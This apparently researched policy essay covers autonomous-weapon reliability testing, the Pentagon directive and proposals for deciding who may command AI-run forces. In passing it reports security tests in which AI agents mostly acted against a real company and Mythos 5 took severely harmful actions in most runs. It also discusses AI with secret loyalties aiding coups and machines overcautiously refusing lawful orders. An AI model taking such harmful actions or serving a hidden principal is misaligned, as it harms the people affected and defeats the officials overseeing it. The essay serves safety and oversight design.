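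### Why it takes 30,000 uses to show that errors are rare

In the directive, the Pentagon sets no numerical limit on wrong attacks. It aims to reduce them to "acceptable levels" and makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing minimum thresholds of risk and reliability. Scharre welcomes this as a step towards deciding how safe a weapon must be. But a threshold is useful only if tests can show that the weapon meets it.

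Take a threshold of one wrong attack in 10,000 uses. If *p* is the chance of a wrong attack in one use, the chance of avoiding one is 1 − *p*. The chance of avoiding one in *n* independent uses is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

A weapon with an error rate of exactly one in 10,000 has about a 90 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 uses without a wrong attack. A clean record of that length therefore proves very little. For 95 per cent confidence, the test must be long enough that such a weapon would pass by luck only 5 per cent of the time:

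(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05.

Taking the natural logarithm of both sides and dividing gives

*n* = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − *p*).

With *p* = 0.0001, this is −2.99573 / −0.000100005, or about 29,956 uses without a wrong attack. When *p* is small, 3 / *p* is a good approximation.

| Error rate to rule out | Uses needed with no wrong attack |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 |
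| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 |

A single wrong attack during testing raises the number of trials needed to meet the 1-in-10,000 threshold to about 47,400. At 20 trials a day, even testing with no wrong attacks would take about four years. A programme that can run only 500 trials could not rule out an error rate of one in 170, even if it recorded no wrong attacks.

Simulations are much faster than live trials, but they only show how the weapon behaves in the simulated world. Engineers can use them to find faults and choose the most informative live trials. A million simulated attacks are weaker evidence than a million real ones, because every run may contain the same mistake about how a radar or an enemy behaves.

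The Pentagon would also have to define a "use". For an air-defence system, each friendly aircraft that passes is an opportunity for error, even if the system never fires. At a rate of one wrong attack per 10,000 flights, the 41,000 coalition flights of 2003 would have led to about four wrong attacks in a month, twice the number of allied aircraft that Patriot actually shot down.

### Why updates and new surroundings reduce the value of past tests

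The calculation assumes that the weapon and its surroundings stay the same. A software update can change the error rate, so earlier trials count as evidence for the new version only where engineers can show that its behaviour has not changed. If the military updated a weapon every 30 days and wanted the same proof for each version, it would need about 1,000 error-free trials a day.

The Pentagon therefore requires less testing after an update. Testers must check that critical safety features have not deteriorated, and must examine any new operating states. They have to repeat operational tests of the whole system only in some cases. Reduced testing is sensible for a small change to a separate part, such as the colour of a warning light. It is riskier for a neural network, because training it on new images can change how it classifies old ones.

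The rules also require the military to show, before a weapon's final senior review, that engineers can reprogram it quickly to correct unintended behaviour. Fast corrections are valuable in a war, but they work against long testing because each one makes the earlier tests less relevant. Engineers could reduce this problem by keeping the limits on time, area and targets in a separate component that they rarely change.

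New surroundings cause a similar problem. Suppose that a share *u* of uses takes place in conditions that the tests did not include, and that the error rate in those conditions is *q*. The overall error rate is then

(1 − *u*)*p* + *uq*.

Even if the weapon never makes a mistake in familiar conditions, a 5 per cent error rate in the other 1 per cent of uses gives one wrong attack in 2,000, five times the limit in the example. The Patriot clock error of 1991 was a failure of this kind, because eight-hour tests would have missed it however many were run.

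Anthropic's security tests show that an average can hide such conditions. Six of the 141,006 runs were harmful, which would meet the 1-in-10,000 standard with 95 per cent confidence if the runs were independent. But in replays of the moments when one agent faced a real company, it usually acted against that company. The overall rate was low mainly because few runs led to a real target.

An enemy would try to create the conditions in which a weapon fails, so the weapon's error rate could be much higher in war than in tests. Testers should report results separately for each type of terrain, weather, jamming and target. Commanders could then limit the weapon to conditions in which it has a good record, and require a person's approval in all others.

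### Arguments for and against the directive

Human Rights Watch acknowledges that the United States was the first country to publish such a detailed policy on autonomous weapons. The directive has substantial advantages over having no common standard. Its testing rules apply however the military buys a weapon, including through a fast purchasing programme. It also allows the Pentagon to approve useful defences without giving every autonomous weapon the same freedom.

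The deputy secretary of defence can waive senior review in cases of urgent military need, which is a serious weakness. Under the 2012 text, three officials had to request the waiver together, but now any one of four can do so. The 2012 text also did not allow legal review to be waived. The new text drops that exception, although a separate paragraph still requires the armed services to carry out legal reviews. The general testing rules still apply under a waiver, but senior officials no longer have to check the results. An expiry date on the waiver would help, because the weapon may stay in service long after the urgent need has passed.

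Critics also object that the Pentagon has never defined "appropriate levels of human judgment". The flexible phrase has some merit, since a crew facing a missile has less time than officers planning a strike for the next day, but it makes violations hard to identify. For example, the 20-second approvals that Israeli officers described in the Lavender case might or might not meet the American standard. The Pentagon could keep the phrase but state, for each weapon, how long the operator has to decide, what information the operator sees, and whether the weapon may fire if the operator does nothing.

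Human Rights Watch's objection that the 2023 version no longer refers to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties" is weaker, because the armed forces must still guard against unauthorised people interfering with a weapon. A better example of softened wording is the change from measures that "ensure" a weapon works as expected to ones that "provide sufficient confidence", which Scharre also calls a softer requirement. The new wording is at least statistically more accurate, because no finite number of tests can guarantee that a weapon will never fail.

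Outsiders cannot easily judge how well the review works. A Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet needed a review. After the 2023 update, officials repeatedly declined to discuss specific weapons, according to DefenseScoop (2023). Secrecy about a weapon's weaknesses is reasonable, but publishing the yearly number of reviews, rejections and waivers would reveal little to an enemy.

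Rules also need people to enforce them. In 2025, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered large staff cuts at the operational testing office, which must set standards for realistic tests and evaluate the results. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO review which found that a separate office, which teaches the military to use AI responsibly, had only three of its ten authorised posts filled in February. GAO also surveyed officials on ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample is small and some projects were at an early stage, but the military would rely on such monitoring to learn when new surroundings had made its tests obsolete.

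Senator Ruben Gallego fears that the rewrite will make this worse. In a letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026) asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if the new version sped up deployment, shortened testing or limited human judgment. He also asked how it would prevent autonomous systems from attacking American troops. Trump's memorandum calls for reliable and controllable AI systems as well as faster adoption, according to *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026). But a short deadline for putting a weapon into service would leave less time to prove that it is reliable.

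### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The same disagreement about reliability led to a conflict between the Pentagon and Anthropic in early 2026. On 9 January Hegseth ordered a policy requiring suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their AI models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed its safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. It said the models were not reliable enough for such weapons. In February and March the Pentagon took what Arms Control Today calls "unprecedented coercive actions" against the company.

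The Pentagon's demand was about who should set the limits, and it was not evidence that the models were reliable. The Pentagon can reasonably argue that elected governments, not suppliers, should decide how armed forces use lawful equipment. The military would also test the complete weapon, including controls outside the AI model, and Anthropic might not see classified results. But a use that is lawful in principle can still be unsafe with a particular model.

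Anthropic's later test results support its caution, especially those from a simulated test in which Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in most runs. Anthropic designed that test to provoke such actions, so the result does not show how often the model would attack the wrong target in war, but it is strong evidence against relying on the model's judgment alone. A supplier's refusal is also a weak safeguard, because the Pentagon can turn to a competitor that accepts its terms.

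In June, responding to questions about new targeting doctrine, a Pentagon official said that a person is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the doctrine, which the military approved in April, envisages AI starting actions while people monitor it, and suggests that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems. The official may have described current practice accurately, but the directive does not require the Pentagon to keep a person in the loop.

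International rules do not fill this gap. The 2026 UN talks in Geneva produced no binding requirement that autonomous weapons be reliable or that operators be able to switch them off. In September negotiators removed a requirement for "predictable and reliable" operation from the draft, according to Segye Ilbo's *미·러 주도로 빠진 ‘AI 무기 안전장치’…유엔 자율무기 규제 ‘후퇴’ 논란*, which relays a Washington Post report based on unnamed sources. It is unclear whether the draft included anything on switching weapons off. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reports that in November governments gave themselves two more years to develop proposals, which may not be binding.

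## Proposals for AI-run forces: who can give orders when identity is in doubt

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is mainly about testing and approving them. A force in which AI had replaced most soldiers would also need rules for whose orders to obey when its access list was wrong or two commanders disagreed. No army has such a force yet, so the proposals for one are based on argument and on experience with people and simpler machines.

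### Soldiers who can refuse an order

The most detailed proposals are in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power over a country. *AI-Enabled Coups* argues that even a dictator depends on soldiers and officials who can question or refuse orders, and that robots loyal to one person would remove that limit. In one of its scenarios, a government under military threat buys robots trained to obey both the law and the head of state. Nobody specifies which takes priority, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

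*Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, a later Forethought article, adds the real example of several South Korean commanders who refused orders during a constitutional crisis in 2024. Forethought thinks their refusal probably prevented something worse. But refusal is far from reliable. Davidson and his co-authors also cite more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, many of which involved soldiers.

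The 2025 report covers people who seize power deliberately, using AI much more capable than today's. It does not cover lost cards or clerical errors, which a machine may be unable to distinguish from a deliberate plot. If the defence minister's name disappears from the access list, the list looks the same whether a plotter removed the name or a clerk deleted the wrong line. In either case, a human sentry might recognise the minister and telephone someone.

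### Which remedies also prevent mistakes

Forethought proposes rules for the legitimate use of AI, technical measures to enforce them, and ways for several independent people or institutions to intervene. Its central rule for the military is that no one person should control enough AI systems to stage a coup. An army could keep its normal hierarchy and put junior officers in charge of small groups of machines, so that a general could command a large force only through other people. Alternatively, commanding a large group of machines could require several people's approval, with more approvals for bigger changes of objective, and a court could perhaps veto unlawful orders. More tentatively, Forethought suggests banning autonomous weapons from firing on the country's own citizens, which would leave only human soldiers to deal with an insurrection.

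The technical measures include audits for secret loyalties, meaning hidden training that makes a system serve one person while appearing to serve everyone. Forethought also proposes stress tests, as realistic as possible, in which a team tries to obtain an unrestricted model and plant such a loyalty.

Most of these remedies have some value against error, but not all.

| Remedy | Against a coup | Against a mistake |
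|---|---|---|
| Several people approve large operations | One plotter cannot act alone | One wrong entry does less damage |
| Junior officers each command a few machines | A plotter needs many helpers | Many people could notice a wrong order |
| Several suppliers | One corrupted product is not enough | A software fault affects only part of the force |
| Off-switch that does not depend on the AI | Stops machines that join a coup | Stops machines following a false order, if someone notices in time |
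| Audits for secret loyalties | Can expose a system that serves one person | Little, because an honest system also obeys a wrong list |

The stress tests would be much more useful for guarding against error if the testers also made ordinary mistakes on purpose. They could delete the defence minister from a training copy of the list, let a general's card expire during an exercise, and record how the machines respond.

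Using several suppliers works only if their products are really different. Forethought warns that if several manufacturers rely on one company's AI to design their weapons, that company could compromise them all. In AXRP's interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggests letting one company's system control a robot while another company's system can shut it down. That would help against a fault in either product, but not against a wrong access list if both systems read the same copy. Similarly, one wrong name in a shared security test apparently led several companies' AI agents to the same victim. The second system should therefore get its information from a different office.

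A second system with the power to stop the robot also adds a new way for a mission to fail. If each system wrongly stops one mission in 100 (an invented figure), independently of the other, together they wrongly stop almost two in 100. That rate is acceptable for a patrol but may be too high for an air-defence battery.

In its later article, Forethought proposes limits on how much autonomous force one person can command, approval by several people, and geofencing, which confines a weapon to a set area. It also wants complete logs of how governments use AI, with automatic alerts to a court or a committee of Congress when a system behaves suspiciously. The alerts would also help after an innocent error, because someone outside the ministry would learn of it. Forethought notes that the American rules on autonomous weapons exist only as a Pentagon directive, which an administration can withdraw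 at any time, and wants Congress to put such limits into law.

### AI that follows the law

A human soldier has a duty to refuse some orders. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes something similar for AI agents, arguing that designers should make them obey human laws. It defines these agents as systems that can do computer-based tasks as well as human experts. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that before entrusting an agent with public power, a government must verify that it will obey the law "even when instructed not to."

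*The Law-Following AI Framework* (Hernandez Delgado, 2025) critiques the proposal and identifies its main innovation as giving AI agents legal duties without the full rights of a legal person. In an army, an illegal order to a machine would then be invalid in itself, and the machine would have its own duty not to carry it out. People would still have to answer for the order, since imprisoning a machine would serve no purpose.

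Law-following AI is at an early stage, and O'Keefe and colleagues call their article on it "only a first step". In *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026) describe it as a "plausibly desirable" form of AI. Forethought supports the proposal but lists basic open questions, including which laws an agent should follow and how it should judge whether an action would probably break one.

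The proposal has one large advantage when an access list is wrong. A minister's authority comes from a lawful appointment, and the list is only evidence of that appointment. A system designed to follow the law therefore has a reason to look further when the two disagree, unlike one designed simply to obey the list. It still has to find out whether the appointment is genuine, and it cannot learn that from its legal training.

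### Proving which agent acts for whom

The US standards institute NIST is working on part of this problem for businesses. In February 2026 its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) ask how to identify an agent, how to issue, update and revoke its keys, and how an agent can prove that it may take a particular action. They also ask how to link an agent to the person it acts for, and how to keep logs that nobody can alter.

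One of the existing standards they consider is OAuth, under which a server issues a token that sets out what its holder may do. A military version might work like this:

1. The minister's staff agent asks a server for permission to pass on one order.
2. The server checks that the minister may give the order and that the agent may act for her.
3. It issues a signed token that names the minister, the agent, the order and an expiry time.
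4. Each unit checks the signature, the expiry time and its own limits before it obeys.

A thief who stole this token could repeat only one order for a short time. But delegation also spreads mistakes. If someone accidentally deletes the minister's identity, the server will refuse tokens to every agent that acts for her, and her whole office will be unable to give orders. Another standard on the list, SCIM, can automatically create, update and remove identities across many systems. This is very useful when a key is stolen, but it would also spread a clerk's error to every unit within minutes.

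NIST has published no finished guidance of this kind for armed forces. Booth and colleagues initially limit the project to agents inside organisations that can control and watch them, excluding agents from untrusted outside sources. Their paper drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, 2026, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*). The centre has since released a summary of them and is taking further comments on a rolling basis (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*; "SI" stands for super intelligence). In a post based on the comments, NIST wrote that many of the difficulties with agents have troubled identity management for decades. The law firm Pillsbury notes that NIST's work on agents is not binding but that its frameworks often influence procurement, so parts of it could reach military suppliers.

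An order with a valid token can still be unclear. "Hold the airport" could mean defending it, grounding all aircraft, or keeping everyone out, including the government. In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army, Freestone points out that everyday language is ambiguous and depends on context. Armies reduce the risk of misunderstanding with fixed vocabulary, standard formats and readback, in which the receiver repeats the order. An AI unit should therefore read back the place, the duration and the force it believes it may use. Freestone recommends against using language models for autonomous decisions or tasks that require a high level of trust.

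### A minister missing from the access list

An invented case shows how the proposals would work. A country's army consists mostly of AI-controlled vehicles and drones. During a political crisis, a junior official with the same surname as the defence minister resigns, and at 16:10 a clerk removes the minister from the access list by mistake. At 18:00 the minister orders all units back to barracks. A colonel who is still on the list orders them to hold the capital's airport.

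The minister's card passes authentication, so the system has good evidence of who she is. She fails authorisation because the list no longer gives her the power to command. The colonel passes both checks. He may be part of a plot, or he may have read the same list and concluded that nobody above him was in charge.

The units cannot determine whether the deletion was an error, a lawful dismissal or the first step of a coup, so a good rule has to give a tolerable result in all three cases.

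| Rule | The deletion was an error | The minister was lawfully dismissed | The colonel arranged the deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the list | Units disobey their rightful commander | Correct result | The plot succeeds |
| Hold position | Nobody moves | Nobody moves | The plot may succeed with other forces |
| Require three of five officials | The others can support the minister | The others can support the colonel | The colonel needs more supporters |
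| Ask an independent registrar | The minister's power returns | Correct result | The plot fails unless it also controls the registrar |

Obeying the list is fast and predictable, and it is right whenever the list is right. However, a deleted minister who keeps giving orders is quite likely to still hold office. Suppose ministers lawfully leave office once every two years, and an error deletes a serving minister once a century. Suppose also that one in 100 ministers who leave keeps giving orders, while a wrongly deleted one always does. Over 200 years, one of the 100 ministers who lawfully left would keep giving orders, as would both of those deleted by mistake, so two of the three would still be in office. The figures are invented, but they show why the system should consider what a person does after being deleted.

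Holding position is not neutral, because it carries out the colonel's order if the units are already at the airport and the minister's if they are in barracks. Davidson raises a more serious problem in the AXRP interview. If 10 per cent of an AI force were secretly loyal to a plotter and the other 90 per cent responded to any constitutional confusion by doing nothing, the 10 per cent could win. Lawmakers therefore need to choose a default in advance. The units might continue to guard parliament and defend themselves, but start no new operations and attack no new targets, a limit the Pentagon's 2012 directive placed on some drones that had lost contact.

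The quorum rule could use the head of government, the defence minister, the army's chief of staff, the speaker of parliament and a senior judge, with any three able to approve a major order. The other four know the minister personally and can support her without waiting for anyone to repair the list. With the invented figures from the nuclear section, losing her vote raises the chance of a lockout from 0.12 to about 1.4 per cent, which is still lower than the 5 per cent for a single commander.

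A registrar would be a court or public office that keeps the original appointment documents and rules only on who holds a given post now. It has to work from its own records, because a copy of the army's list would contain the clerk's mistake. It also needs someone on duty at night. In this example, the registrar is the best of the four options if it can reply within minutes. Otherwise, the quorum is a good reserve.

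The rules can work together:

1. The system notices that a senior person's card is genuine, that someone removed her entry less than two hours ago, and that two orders conflict.
2. It marks the command as disputed, tells both commanders and alerts the other officials.
3. It continues existing guard duties and self-defence, but starts no new operation.
4. It asks the registrar who holds the post, over a separate communication link.
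5. If no answer arrives within 15 minutes, three of the five officials can decide.
6. If they cannot be reached or cannot agree, the units keep to the default set by law.

### The minister at the gate

Suppose the minister now drives to army headquarters to correct the error in person. An AI guard controls the gate. Her face and card match her old record, but she has no permission to enter.

A missing permission is enough for the guard to label someone "unknown", but not "intruder". To call someone an intruder, the guard should have evidence of what that person is doing, such as cutting a fence or driving through a barrier after a warning. Even against an intruder, lethal force would require a threat to life. Treating a missing permission as evidence of intrusion would be similar to the Patriot computer's mistake in 2003, when it treated a missing transponder reply as one of the signs of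 an enemy missile.

The guard can keep the gate closed whichever label is correct, ask the minister to wait somewhere safe, and call a person. This delays her but has very little effect on the base. A real attacker could use the wait to get closer to the building, so the waiting area should be outside the inner barrier. If the guard had to choose between opening the gate and using force, the people who designed the site without a third option would be mainly at fault.

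The list could also help if it kept a record of deletions. If the defence minister's entry has been erased, a guard checking the list can't tell the minister from a stranger. An entry reading "defence minister, removed at 16:10 today by clerk 7" would give the guard a strong reason to call the registrar. Software engineers can provide this with little effort by marking entries as removed instead of erasing them.

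If the only people who can repair the list work inside the gate, a minister or clerk deleted from the list could not reach them. The repair office should be in a separate building that does not use the same list to control its doors.

### When someone steals the minister's card

In another version, the minister is still in office but a thief has her card. He orders the units back to barracks because his allies want the airport undefended. Applying fewer checks to orders that reduce the use of force would be dangerous here, because it would make it easier for the thief to remove the airport's defenses.

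Designers can separate the two problems by keeping two records, one of who holds each post and one of which cards are valid.

| Card | Person's authority | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | On the list | Obey, within the normal limits |
| Valid | Removed from the list | Treat the command as disputed and ask the registrar |
| Cancelled | On the list | Ask for another proof of identity |
| Cancelled | Removed from the list | Refuse, and report the attempt |

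If the minister's authority and her card are recorded separately, reporting the card stolen cancels only the card. She could then prove her identity in person to two officials, who would approve a new one. If a single record covered both, the report could also remove her authority and lock her out until someone restored it.

The hardest case is a theft that nobody has noticed. The defence minister's card is valid and she is on the list, so the system carries out the thief's orders. A registrar would not help, because it would confirm only that she is the defence minister, not that she is the one using the card. A quorum would help because the thief would need two more approvals. Calling the minister through a separate channel before a large troop movement would also help, and a short delay would give her time to see an alert about an order she never gave.

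### Who controls the list

In every version of this scenario, whoever edits the list has great power. That person could delete a rival, add a friend or put a general under a new superior without using force. This is the strongest objection to relying on lists and quorums, and better encryption does not remove it, because the edits would be properly signed.

Several measures would make abuse harder. No one should be able to both edit the list and command units. Two officials from different institutions should approve any change to a senior post. The person affected and the other senior officials should receive notice at once, and the change should take effect only after a delay, perhaps 24 hours. A delay would be dangerous after a card is stolen, but with two records the army can cancel the card immediately and still delay any change to the person's post. The quorum could remove a minister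 without the delay if necessary, for example if she is leading a coup.

The number of approvals must also stay fixed. If the rule required a majority of the people listed, a plotter who deleted four of the five officials would leave one person with full control. If the rule always requires three approvals, deleting three officials leaves nobody able to approve a major order. This lockout is bad, but it doesn't give the plotter command over the units.

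Forethought suggests taking a digital fingerprint of an AI model after training and storing it in several safe places. The fingerprint is a short number calculated from the whole file, and even a tiny change to the file gives a different number. The same method would work for an access list. Parliament, the courts and the ministry could each keep the fingerprint of the latest approved list, and every unit could check its own copy against it each hour. This would reveal secret edits and corrupted or outdated copies, but not an edit that the right officials had approved by mistake.

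None of this is enough if one faction controls every institution that approves the changes. Software cannot solve that political problem, although a record that nobody can alter would at least show who made each change.

### Jamming and delay

An enemy who knows that disputes make units pause will try to cause one. He could jam the link to the registrar or use a stolen card to send a conflicting order. Whether a pause is worth the risk depends on what each mistake costs. Let *d* be the chance that a disputed order is illegitimate, *H* the harm from obeying an illegitimate order, and *L* the loss from delaying a legitimate one. Waiting is better when

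*dH* > (1 − *d*)*L*.

If *d* is one-third, as for the deleted minister's orders in the example, waiting is better only when *H* is more than twice *L*. An enemy can make waiting the worse choice by attacking during the dispute, because delay then does much more harm, so a dispute should never suspend air defence or the defence of a unit under fire. Only people with a genuine card should be able to start a dispute, and a card repeatedly used to start false disputes should lose that power. Commanders also need more than one link to the registrar, preferably including a cable that is hard to jam.

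Quorums are slow, and five busy officials cannot approve every patrol, so they should decide only a few kinds of order, such as moving forces into the capital, entering a parliament or changing who commands a large unit. Each official can have a named deputy, and the group can approve plans in advance for emergencies that leave no time for a meeting. A looser alternative is to put many junior officers in charge of a few machines each, which avoids votes altogether. This is more robust, because a wrong order has to pass many people who might object, but it gives up some of the staff savings that made an AI force attractive.

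### Orders that may be illegal

A machine that can refuse illegal orders will sometimes refuse legal ones. It might decline to clear a road during a flood because the emergency law is unusual, or refuse to fire on invaders who have taken off their uniforms. Forethought accepts that overly cautious rules have drawbacks and that leaders would find them easier to remove. In its later article, it also takes seriously the risk that safeguards slow a democracy down as it competes with foreign rivals.

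A system that doubts an order can refuse it provisionally. In Burak Oktenli's commentary for the Modern War Institute, the system can act, hand the decision to a person, hold or abort, depending on what is at stake. A doubtful order could go to a duty officer and a military lawyer, who would have to sign it under their own names. This would restore some of the protection that human soldiers provide, as long as the person who gave the order did not choose the reviewers. The system should refuse outright only in a few cases that are easy to recognise, such as an order to fire on a sitting parliament.

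The model may also get the law wrong. Forethought considers three ways for it to interpret unclear rules and finds a danger in each. If it goes by what a rule's writers intended, it gives them great power, and they may have had intentions that nobody else knew about. If it follows a committee or court, that body could use its rulings to seize power. If it relies on its own reading of the text, someone may find a loophole. In the interview with AXRP, Davidson suggests that the model could predict how supreme court judges would decide if they were acting in good faith. This is better than obeying whatever the judges say, but "good faith" is hard to define, and the prediction would be least reliable in a constitutional crisis with no precedent.

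A leader could also use AI to write a convincing legal argument for a coup, or to divide the operation into small legal steps. Moving a unit to the airport, closing a road and parking vehicles near parliament may each be lawful. Oktenli warns that a control which checks each action separately cannot detect where the sequence is leading. The mechanism that approves orders should therefore check where all the units would end up, and send the plan to the quorum if together they would surround the government.

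Forethought's most practical recommendation is to test both the rules and the models on a huge number of unusual cases, including absurd ones, before deployment. Legislators should see the results, because some of the answers are political. Filan, who interviewed Davidson, pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and Davidson agreed that machines that always enforced current law might make some good changes impossible. The designers of an AI army would have to decide, years in advance, many such questions that human soldiers decide as they arise. A parliament should openly approve the designers' decisions before the machines replace the soldiers.
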